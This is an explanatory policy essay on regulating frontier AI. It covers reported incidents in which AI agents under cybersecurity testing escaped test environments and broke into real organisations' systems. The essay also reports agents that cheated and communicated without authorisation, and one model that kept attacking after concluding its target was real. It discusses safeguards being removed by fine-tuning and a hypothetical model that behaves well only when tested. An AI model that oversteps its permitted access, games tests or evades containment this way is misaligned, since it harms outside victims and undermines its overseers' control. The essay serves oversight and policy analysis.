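OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the worst case, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful code from a Claude model ran on 15 real computers. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

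In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had behaved similarly. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had changed another company's internal systems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations without the testers' approval, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

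The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from one of 35 runs, or about 3%. The other actions came from nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%. The 21% figure is alarming, but it isn't a general rate of misbehaviour, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left.

OpenAI's review of its past activity found more cases in September, and the company notified dozens of third parties (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026). Some were minor. OpenAI's agents, for example, read only public information on two US Securities and Exchange Commission websites (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Others affected people. Agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, and Parekh (2026) adds in *AI*, a newsletter that summarises press reports,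 that OpenAI could not notify those users.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. The figure came from unnamed sources. It includes both failed and successful attempts, and it counts real-world events together with tests in which the company was trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm.

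The total is also large because companies run so many tests. In one set of experiments, Anthropic gave its Opus 5.5 model tasks that it could not complete without escaping its test environment, and reported that the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Anthropic's search for actual break-ins found six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate of escape attempts describes how models tend to behave, but the break-in rate is a better guide to how often outsiders get hurt.

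None of this was serious by the standard of the frontier laws, but it was by ordinary standards, because a person who broke into Hugging Face and copied its data could expect a criminal investigation.

### Dangerous models or careless tests

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Claude's instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, Claude did have internet access, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Irregular said the Meta case had the same cause and involved no escape, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

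The testers had also switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, such as filters that block hacking, to measure the most a model could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make such compromises more than 100 times rarer. Andrew Soltan, an Oxford researcher quoted in Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026), concluded that the case showed why safeguards are vital and was not one of "AI going rogue on its own".

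If that is the whole explanation, existing law may be enough. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A victim can also sue a company that failed to take reasonable care.

This explanation fits Anthropic and Meta better than OpenAI. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet connection, but its models got around the isolation. Its agents had also first reached the internet without permission in May, during training and before the hacking tests. Cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the prototype.

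Even Anthropic's cases weren't due only to the set-up. In all four runs against one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real, but carried on. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, which is encouraging, but the evidence is a single run.

Badly designed tasks made matters worse at both OpenAI and AISI. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some of AISI's tasks wrongly appeared to have no permitted solution. Better tests would help, but customers also give agents impossible tasks, usually without knowing that they are impossible. In some of AISI's runs, the agent broke the rules even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

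Existing law has weaknesses here too. Computer crime statutes generally require intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malice by OpenAI. A victim that hasn't noticed a break-in can't sue over it. Most security rules require a company to protect its own systems from intruders, but OpenAI needed to contain its own agents.

The companies did not invent these events, though some critics suspected marketing. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London told Xinhua that OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model's abilities "conveniently serves as an ad for it". The companies may well have enjoyed the attention, but AISI does not sell models, and Hugging Face announced the attack before anyone had linked it to OpenAI.

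The two explanations have more similar legal implications than their supporters suggest. Testers will have to switch off every new model's filters to find out what it can do, so the conditions for an accident will keep recurring. That justifies a duty to contain and monitor models before release, even if every incident so far was a set-up error. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such errors "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. OpenAI requested changes to SB 53 that included compulsory monitoring during training and evaluation.

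A containment rule shouldn't simply ban internet access. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that tests must be as close as possible to real conditions to measure a model's abilities. A developer that kept every test offline might release a model without knowing what criminals could do with it. Live monitoring and the power to stop a run quickly would let developers learn more than a ban would. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had such monitoring at the time, but didn't use it on those tests.

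None of this evidence supports limiting how much AI research a company does. It also provides little information about ordinary internal use, in which staff use models for their work, because the known cases arose during training or testing.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model could find security flaws in software, though no rule required the company to do so. Anthropic gave access to selected companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

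The decision is good evidence that a developer can recognise a danger before release. But the danger was mainly misuse by outsiders, which the developer could prevent by keeping the model from the public. The case of Mythos Preview therefore supports a duty to test models before release, and a power to delay their release, more than it supports rules on training.

It also shows how much depended on one company's judgement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the announcement "fear-based marketing", and a rival that shared his view could have released a similar model the same week. Altman's accusation looks weaker now that OpenAI's models have broken into another company, though that doesn't prove Anthropic described its model accurately.

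A restricted release is also less secure than keeping a model inside the company. Anthropic investigated a report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview through a supplier, according to VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* (2026). The site cites Reuters as saying that the users did not use the model for hacking, and Anthropic as saying that it had seen no effect on its core systems. California's definition of deployment would probably cover the restricted release, because the selected companies were third parties and were not given access mainly to evaluate the model.

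Withholding a model from release does not prevent accidents inside the company. In the same month that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to protect other people's software, a model it was testing got into a real organisation's systems, and Anthropic did not find out until July.

### How much of its own research AI does

The other argument for early duties is speed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. A higher share could leave people less time to check each new model, though it isn't harmful in itself.

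Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. To produce such a percentage, a company has to divide its research into pieces, decide whether a person or the AI led each one, and add them up. Each step affects the result. If Claude led 26 pieces that took two hours each and people led 74 that took 20 hours each, Claude's share would be 26% by number of pieces but only about 3% by hours. Neither figure accounts for the importance of each piece, and choosing which experiment to run may matter more than running fifty.

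The rater can also wrongly credit Claude with leading work that people led. If it did this for one in twenty such pieces, the February figure would have been about 5% even if Claude had led nothing. The actual figure was under 1%, which suggests that this error was rare in February. It may have become more common since, because researchers who give an agent brief instructions leave less evidence that they led the work. A rater might also favour a model from its own family, and outsiders do not have the records to check.

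Even if the 26% figure were accurate, it would not measure how much faster research had become. If it were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while people did the rest at the same speed as before, the work would finish about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain would be smaller if Claude's share were mostly extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.

These problems make the level uncertain, but they probably can't fully explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The figure is a good reason to require regular measurement of internal research, but a weaker reason to impose a cap, because nobody has yet linked the rise to a particular harm.

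### Harms that begin with release

Most crime that involves AI can happen only once people outside the developer can use the model. A fraudster, for example, can't use a model that only its developer's staff can reach, unless somebody steals it. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that AI companies signed an open letter in August 2026 predicting that people would use AI models for a growing number of increasingly complicated cyberattacks in the months ahead.

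OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the company's safeguards by stage. OpenAI contains models during research, watches them closely during internal deployment, and guards against misuse and misalignment at scale once customers have them. The main risks can also be sorted roughly by stage.

| Risk | When harm can begin | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gets into outside systems during training or tests | Training | Confirmed at several companies |
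| Someone steals an unreleased model | Training | Not among the incidents described above |
| AI speeds up research faster than people can check it | Internal use | Rapid growth in AI's share of research, no known harm |
| Customers use a model for fraud or hacking | Release | Companies expect more and harder attacks |
| An agent exceeds its instructions while working for a customer | Release | AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests |
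| A tool makes errors in a hospital or bank | Use for a task | Epic's sepsis tool missed two-thirds of cases |

The first and fifth rows can have the same cause. A model that keeps trying to complete an impossible task in a test may do the same for a customer. Safeguards make this rarer after release, but the model also does far more work. If the example developer ran 100,000 tests before launch and one in 1,000 went wrong, it would have 100 incidents. If safeguards then cut the rate to one in 100,000 and customers gave the model 50 million tasks, there would be 500 incidents after launch. A company that publishes a model's weights can't count on the safeguards, since users can remove them.

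Most people are therefore still first exposed to the risks when a model is released. A law that covered only training and testing would miss most of the victims, including people harmed by fraud and bad medical tools.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The public record consists mostly of cases that companies chose to look for and describe. In September OpenAI started a voluntary scheme for reporting misaligned behaviour, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports covering the previous six months. To compare the stages of a model's development and use, researchers would also need to know whether the safeguards were on, how much each incident harmed the victim, and how many runs took place at each stage, since ten break-ins in 1,000 runs would call for very different laws from ten in 100 million.

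They would also need a search for victims that doesn't depend on the developers. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told Bloomberg that there may be victims nobody knows about. Transluce, an AI research lab, has shown that outsiders can find some of them. It used data on the open web to identify a failed attempt on a US Department of Education website by agents that appeared to come from OpenAI.

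The most useful experiment would be to repeat the hacking tests with proper containment and solvable tasks, first with the usual safeguards and then without them. If agents stopped reaching outside systems even without the safeguards, careless testing would be the better explanation. Something like part of this experiment has already happened at OpenAI. The company tightened its security after July, but on 20 September an agent still escaped its test environment, according to Parekh's summary of a Fortune report. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but training continued for another two and a half hours until staff stopped it. OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models for the second time in three months.

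One escape is too little evidence to answer this question, since OpenAI had not finished its security work, but a year of results from several developers would answer it. If no outsiders were harmed in that time, a duty to contain and monitor models would probably be enough before release. If agents kept getting out of environments that independent experts had judged secure, there would be a strong case for requiring a regulator's approval before the next large training run.

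For automated research, people outside Anthropic could rate a random sample of the work its models rated, without seeing the models' ratings. They could then check whether capabilities improved faster in months when AI did a larger share of the work, and whether safety testing kept up.

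## Who along the supply chain can prevent harm?

Before release, only the developer can contain a model, because nobody else has it. Afterwards, the developer, the start-up and the hospital in the running example can all affect whether a patient comes to harm, and each knows things the others don't. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, describes a similar chain in which a software company adapts a general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes. The model's developer can't anticipate every clinical use, and the software company can't easily find weaknesses it inherited from the model.

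The company that can notice a danger is often not the one that can remove it.

| Danger in the triage tool | Best placed to notice it | Able to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned in training to behave well only when it detects a test | Developer | Developer |
| Fine-tuning on patient records weakened the model's refusals | Start-up, if it repeats the safety tests | Start-up, or the developer if it hosts the model |
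| The tool ranks elderly patients too low | Hospital | Start-up |
| Nurses follow the rankings without checking them | Hospital | Hospital |

If a legislature puts the whole duty on the start-up because it is the last company to change the product before hospitals buy it, it risks changing how much the other companies do to prevent harm.

### A game between two companies

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, used game theory to study this problem. Their model has two players, a developer and a downstream company that adapts the developer's product, like the start-up. The game has four steps:

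1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.
2. The developer chooses how much performance and safety to build in, or withdraws.
3. The start-up sees the result and can add performance or safety, or withdraw.
4. The companies sell the product and split the revenue in fixed shares.

If either company withdraws, both get nothing. In the paper's basic example, revenue equals the product's final performance plus its final safety, and each company receives half. Each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. If the developer builds in performance p₀ and safety s₀, and the finished product has p and s, then

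developer's profit = ½(p + s) − p₀² − s₀²

start-up's profit = ½(p + s) − (p − p₀)² − (s − s₀)²

Without a rule, the start-up adds 0.25 to each quality, because beyond that point another unit costs more than the half-unit of revenue it brings in. The developer does the same for the same reason, so the finished product has a safety of 0.50 and each company earns 0.375. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between the numbers are meaningful.

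Now suppose the law requires the start-up's finished product to have a safety of at least 0.40 and requires nothing of the developer. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the rule lets the developer do no safety work, because the start-up will have to supply the full 0.40 to sell anything. The developer loses 0.05 in revenue because the product is less safe, but saves 0.0625 in costs. Its profit rises to 0.3875, the start-up's falls to 0.2275, and the product's safety drops from 0.50 to 0.40.

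Before the rule existed, the developer had no reason to stop its safety work. The start-up would still have added only its usual 0.25, so the developer would have lost 0.125 in revenue to save 0.0625. The rule protects the developer from most of that loss. Once the start-up is doing only what the law requires, extra safety work by the developer saves the start-up money but doesn't make the final product any safer.

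The same formulas give the results of other rules.

| Minimum safety required | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Start-up's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.40 from the start-up | 0 | 0.40 | 0.3875 | 0.2275 |
| 0.60 from the start-up | 0 | 0.60 | 0.4875 | 0.1275 |
| 0.30 from the developer | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.3725 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 from the developer, 1.00 from the start-up | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

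In this model, a strict rule on the start-up alone raises safety, but the start-up pays for all of it. A rule on the developer alone never backfires. With well-chosen rules on both, the product becomes twice as safe and both companies earn more. Each company normally does too little safety work because half of the resulting revenue goes to the other. When rules bind both, each can rely on the other to do its share, which neither could guarantee by a promise.

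### How much weight the result can bear

The effect does not depend on the particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in every game with this kind of cost, some weak rule backfires if both companies would put some money into safety and performance without a rule. Simulations in which the companies bargained over the revenue split showed the same effect.

The backfire effect may be small, though. In the basic example, a requirement on the start-up alone backfires only if it is between 0.375 and 0.50, so safety can fall by a quarter at most. In the worked case in an earlier version of the paper (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. The range of requirements that backfire widens as the developer takes more of the revenue, from between 0.45 and 0.50 when the developer gets 20% to between 0.30 and 0.50 when it gets 80%.

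The model also assumes that customers pay for safety. Hospitals will probably pay more for a tool that makes fewer mistakes, but few customers will pay a developer extra to protect strangers from a pandemic. If companies would do no safety work without a rule, a weak rule can't reduce it. The result is therefore more relevant to ordinary product safety than to the disasters that frontier laws mostly aim to prevent.

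A real developer also sells one model to thousands of companies, so it would be unlikely to cut safety work for all of them just because one country had set a standard for hospital tools. A single standard for every downstream product would give it a stronger reason to do so. Competition might discourage this, since start-ups could switch to a developer that had done more of the safety work.

The least realistic assumption seems to be that safety is a single quantity that either company can supply. A start-up can't make up for a developer's failure to examine the training run. If the start-up can't meet the standard, it might leave the market, which would give the developer a reason to examine the run. But if neither the start-up nor inspectors can detect a flaw from training, the start-up could pass inspection and sell an unsafe product. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that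 the regulator always knows how safe the product is.

Laufer and colleagues say that their results are theoretical and do not measure the effects of any existing law. Their examples from other industries are suggestive at best. For example, investigators have documented fatal crashes involving delivery contractors who worked under Amazon's strict policies, and Amazon denies liability. This shows that a powerful company can leave responsibility with its contractors, but not that a rule on contractors made the company less careful.

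The study is a good reason not to rely on a downstream rule that requires slightly less than companies already do, but it is not evidence that rules on uses generally make AI less safe. The EU's AI Act, for instance, puts duties on both developers and companies that sell high-risk systems.

### What a modifier can change

In the game, the start-up can only add to the safety it receives. Real modifiers can also reduce it. In a June 2025 draft, Laufer and colleagues left this problem for later work. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a modifier can make a model more dangerous by removing its safeguards or by making it more capable.

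Removing a model's safeguards can be cheap. Researchers have undone a model's training to refuse harmful requests while keeping most of its abilities. One team did this to GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, getting past the company's checks on training data. A modifier can also weaken safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The hospital start-up might train the model only on patient records and still end up with one that more readily gives dangerous advice.

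A modifier can make a model more capable without training it further, by giving it a web browser, connecting several copies so that they work as an agent, or having it produce many answers and pick the best. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others that expressed such gains as the extra training compute needed for the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in compute, and many matched more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

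A fivefold gain on the example developer's model would be like training it with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, well above California's threshold. But the gains were measured on particular tests, and a technique that helps with mathematics may not help with laboratory work. Developers also now build several of these techniques into their models before release, so a modifier can gain less from them than in 2023.

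Williams and colleagues found that verifiable cases of harm from modified models were "surprisingly scarce" when they wrote, possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. News reports about fake pornographic images, for example, rarely establish whether anyone had modified the model that made them.

### Modifiers, developers or the courts

One response is to put legal duties directly on modifiers, such as testing the altered model for new dangerous abilities and reporting incidents. This would reach the company that made the change and knows what the product is for, and it would let a regulator step in when the developer's precautions had failed.

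The main difficulty is the number of modifiers. The website Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Modifiers range from hobbyists to multinational companies. Many know too little about the original model to find its flaws, and those who remove safeguards to commit crimes won't file reports. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit any direct duties to the modifiers most likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level.

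A law could instead make developers responsible for limiting dangerous modifications. Developers are few and well funded, and those that host their own models can screen fine-tuning data, refuse certain changes and test the results. But they can't foresee every modification, and the GPT-4 experiment showed that screening can fail. A developer liable for whatever its customers did might also forbid useful changes. For example, a hospital supplier might be unable to train a model on descriptions of poisoning, even though emergency staff need the model to understand them.

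The least intrusive option is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify how negligence law applies to those who modify models. This would spare harmless firms most of the paperwork. But a victim who sued would still have to show that the modification caused the injury, rather than the original model or the way somebody used it. This is difficult to show, which is also why documented cases are scarce.

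Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and making any rules for developers cover the risks of modification. They also want governments to watch the market and prepare narrow duties for modifiers in case the guidance and developer rules prove inadequate. That order makes sense for models that developers host. But governments could reasonably move sooner to require anyone who fine-tunes a model and sells it for high-risk work to repeat a standard set of safety tests and tell the developer if the results got worse. The start-up could do this cheaply if the developer shared the tests.

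### Europe's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's threshold, the start-up would become the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

Suppose the start-up fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens of patient records. With 400 billion parameters, this takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21 operations.

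That is one five-thousandth of the amount needed to make the start-up a provider. Renting the chips would cost about $2,400 at the price used earlier. To become a provider, the start-up would have to train on five trillion tokens and spend about $12 million. It will fall far short of that, and officials at the EU's AI Office have indicated that they expect very few modifiers to qualify as providers.

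The rule keeps thousands of small companies out of a regime designed for the largest developers, but it is a poor guide to danger. A modification that used 1% of the resources of the original training would fall far below the threshold, and modifiers typically need less than that to add substantial new abilities. Someone could also remove all of the model's refusals without counting as its provider.

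This gap matters less for the start-up, because new triage tools will fall under the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses once those rules take effect. It matters more for a company that strips the safeguards from a model and offers the result as a general chatbot, because that company could escape both those rules and the rules for model providers. Lowering the fraction to a figure such as one-twentieth wouldn't help much, because removing safeguards takes little compute. It would be better to add a duty based on what the modifier did, such as knowingly disabling protections against weapons advice and then offering the model to the public.

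### Downloadable weights

All of this is easier when the developer keeps the weights. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. According to Fast Company Middle East, Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. Soon afterwards Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched its Kimi K3 model and put the full weights online. Moonshot can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded or see what they do with them.

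A legislature can therefore regulate such models mainly by placing duties on developers before publication or on the people who later run the models. Before publication, the developer should test the model as an attacker would use it, with its refusals trained away and useful tools attached. Good behaviour in the original version is weak evidence of safety, since someone may remove the safeguards within a day. After publication, hosting sites can stop offering a model that turns out to be dangerous, but this only slows its spread. Regulators can enforce duties on users such as hospitals and banks, but not on anonymous criminals.

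Opponents reply that such duties would burden open research. Scientists need the weights to study a model's internal workings or to repeat an experiment on an unchanged version. Safety research also depends on access to weights. For example, one of the studies showing how cheaply fine-tuning removes refusals used Meta's downloadable Llama 2. People who modify a model can also find safety problems that the original developer missed, and because they have the weights, they may be better able to fix those problems than a customer who can only send the model requests.

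The industry has mostly sided with open models. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on them, and Masnick reported in Techdirt that OpenAI and Google signed within days of its publication. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, had not signed by 29 July. Both sides have commercial interests, because Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic competes with those models.

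The research objection is much stronger against duties on users than against tests before publication. If every university needed a licence to download a model, many small projects would never start. A duty to test models trained above a high compute threshold would fall on the company that trained the model, not on a student who downloaded it. Research would still suffer if the company responded by keeping the weights private. A law could reduce that loss by letting approved researchers use models that failed the tests, though Meta's first LLaMA model leaked within a week of being released to approved researchers.

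How much these duties could achieve depends partly on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. That estimate is based on general tests of ability, so the lag could be longer for a particular dangerous skill. But if the estimate is roughly right, a developer that carefully guards a hosted model against some misuse may delay that misuse by only a few months, until people can download a comparable model. A testing duty in California or Europe would not necessarily lengthen that delay, because a company elsewhere could release the downloadable model.

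Suppose the example developer had published its weights and discovered six months later that the model behaved well only when it detected a test. The developer could only post a warning and a corrected version, whereas it could have switched off a hosted model for every customer the same day. The start-up would have to see the warning, fine-tune the new version and test it again, and the hospital would then have to install it. Until then, the hospital would keep using the faulty model, and the developer might not know that the hospital had it.

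## Can a regulator check the facts a rule depends on?

Whatever a law targets, someone has to establish the facts that determine first whether the law applies and then whether the company is complying. A law could require the example developer to warn every hospital that uses its faulty model, but if the weights were public, a regulator couldn't tell which hospitals the developer had missed.

The first job is often easy, because the regulator only needs to know whether a company is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is $1 billion a year in AI research spending, the regulator doesn't need an audit to know that a company spending $10 billion is above it. Checking matters most for companies near the threshold and those with a reason to hide the facts.

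### Training compute

The developer has the best records of its training compute, including the model's size, the amount of training text and its chip logs. It could understate the total by leaving out a run, treating one long run as two models, or choosing a counting method that gives a lower figure.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and the revoked 2023 executive order both relied on developers' own figures. Ansari groups Britain with them, although its testing is voluntary. None of the three had an independent technical way to verify a reported figure or detect an undeclared training run. The European Commission can demand documents, which should discourage developers from lying about a known model, but officials have to suspect a hidden run before they can ask about it.

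A company that rents its chips leaves a second record. To send a bill, the cloud operator has to know how many chips the customer used, of what type and for how long. Suppose the example developer rented its 10,000 H100 chips for the twelve-week training run:

10,000 chips × 84 days × 24 hours ≈ 20.2 million chip-hours

At the H100's full theoretical speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, that would be 7.2 × 10^25 operations. The operator could therefore report, without seeing the model or its training data, that the run had not reached SB 53's threshold of 10^26. The run would also have passed the European threshold of 10^25 unless the chips worked at less than 14% of full speed, which is unlikely because it would waste a lot of money.

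This reasoning assumes that the operator knows which number format the chips used. The H100 works about twice as fast with a less precise format. If the developer might have used that format, the ceiling rises to 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the operator can no longer tell from the compute bill whether SB 53 applies.

Cloud operators also see only their own customers' use of their own chips. Ansari cites a RAND analysis showing that a developer could have hidden the training of BLOOM, an earlier language model, by splitting its 5.8 × 10^23 operations into 58 jobs of 10^22. If the jobs were spread over several operators, each would see only modest use. An agency that received reports from all of them could add up the hours if it knew the customers were the same company. A developer that trains in its own data centres, as Google does, has no outside operator to report on it.

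### Which technical checks work now

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of using hardware to monitor AI development, verify companies' claims or enforce limits, and rated how ready each one was. The ratings below are for the methods most relevant to a national regulator.

| Check | What it could show | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours that each customer rented | Usable now |
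| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Whether a rented cluster is probably training a model | Usable now if the customer isn't hiding it |
| Electricity metering | Whether a large cluster is running | Usable now, but only as a rough guide |
| Data centre inspections | Which chips are there on the day | Usable now |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind a large rental | Near term |
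| Registry of advanced chips | Who owns the chips | Near term |
| Meter built into the chip | How many operations it has performed | Needs research |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether the declared process produced the model | Needs research |

The software in the second row identified AI training correctly 95% of the time in tests on ten model designs. At that accuracy, it would still raise many false alarms on a general-purpose cloud. If 200 of 10,000 jobs were AI training and the error rate were the same for both kinds of job, the software would catch 190 of the 200 and wrongly flag 490 of the other 9,800. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

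A meter on the chip would be the most direct way to check compute use. H100 chips already count operations, but the counters were designed for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's basic software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centres.

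Proof of training requires the developer to save copies of the model at intervals and record which data it used between them. An inspector then reruns a few short stretches of training to check whether each produces the next saved copy. Researchers have not yet shown that existing methods are secure, or made them practical for a frontier-scale run.

These ratings are one author's reading of published research, and chip companies may have made more progress in private. Even so, Ansari sensibly advises legislators to fund the immature checks and not to write laws that assume those checks exist. Ansari thinks the tools that work now are enough for domestic reporting rules, while a treaty between rival governments would need the immature ones. A domestic regulator mostly faces companies that want to avoid costs, which are easier to deter than a state with its own chip laboratory.

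The tools could become less useful if developers learn to train across many small sites. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. The example developer's model is 40 times that size, and it is unclear whether this kind of training can keep up with the frontier.

### Is spending easier to verify?

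Spending looks easier to check because businesses already keep accounts for investors and tax authorities. Spending a billion dollars also creates records outside the company, in chip suppliers' invoices, cloud bills and bank transfers. But a company that secretly trains a model on its own chips may leave little outside evidence except its electricity use.

But a company's accounts don't directly show the figure a spending trigger uses. Suppose a company buys $3 billion of chips for research and spreads the cost evenly over five years, as accountants usually do with long-lived equipment. Its accounts show $600 million a year, below a $1 billion threshold, although it paid $3 billion in the first year. A law has to specify which figure counts. Because the FRONTIER Act disregards how a company books its spending, an official can't simply take the figure from an audited statement. Many private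 companies don't publish such statements anyway.

Deciding what counts as AI research is harder still. Suppose a company spends $500 million a year on research staff and $1.5 billion on chips for both research and customers. Its research spending crosses a $1 billion threshold if research takes more than a third of the chips' time. To measure that share, a regulator would need the same chip logs it needs to check training compute. Some uses have no obvious category, such as when a model serves customers and the company saves its answers to train the next one.

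A regulator can find companies more easily by their spending than by their compute. Spending works well when a company has few customers, so that nearly all its costs are research, or when its budget is far above the threshold. Compute is easier to verify for a known training run on rented chips, because the number of chip-hours doesn't depend on how anyone defines research. SB 27 would lose much of the advantage of a spending test, because it counts only research on models above 10^25 operations, so the regulator would need the compute figures first.

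### Capability, internal use and end use

Before release, the developer has the only evidence of what a model can do. It could run weak tests or test a different version from the one it will sell. After release, outsiders can run their own tests. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Carnegie notes that SB 53's compute threshold would not cover those DeepSeek models.

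A regulator can more easily prove that a capability trigger applies than that it doesn't, because testers can miss an ability that a model has. If testers get a model to break into a well-defended server, they have proved that it can, but if they fail, the model may still have that ability.

Internal use leaves records in access logs, chip schedules and staff messages, but these belong to the company, which could leave a model off its list or describe ordinary research as testing. An inspector could look for gaps by comparing the chips' total running time with the work the company had declared. Over 90 days of internal use, the example developer's 10,000 chips could run for 21.6 million chip-hours. If the company's records accounted for only 19 million, the other 2.6 million would be enough for a training run of about 4.6 × 10^24 operations, an eighth the size of the original. The gap might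 also be idle time or poor record-keeping, so the inspector would have to ask the company about it.

Facts about how a model is used are spread among the people who apply it. A health regulator can visit the hospital, read the contract for the triage tool and compare its rankings with what happened to the patients. The start-up might describe the tool as giving "general information" to avoid the rules on high-risk uses, but its sales material and the hospital's routine would probably contradict that. Finding every hospital that uses such a tool is harder, and criminals don't register their use.

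### What an audit can establish

Much of the evidence a regulator needs is confidential, so someone has to examine it inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of audit, each giving outsiders more reason than the last to trust the conclusion. Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI systems and could benefit from wider auditing, but they say openly what the cheaper audits would miss.

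| Level | Length and typical access | What it still can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with a few internal documents | Undisclosed models or training runs; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; samples of training logs, records of how the company divides its chips, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
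| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, complete compute records, power to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

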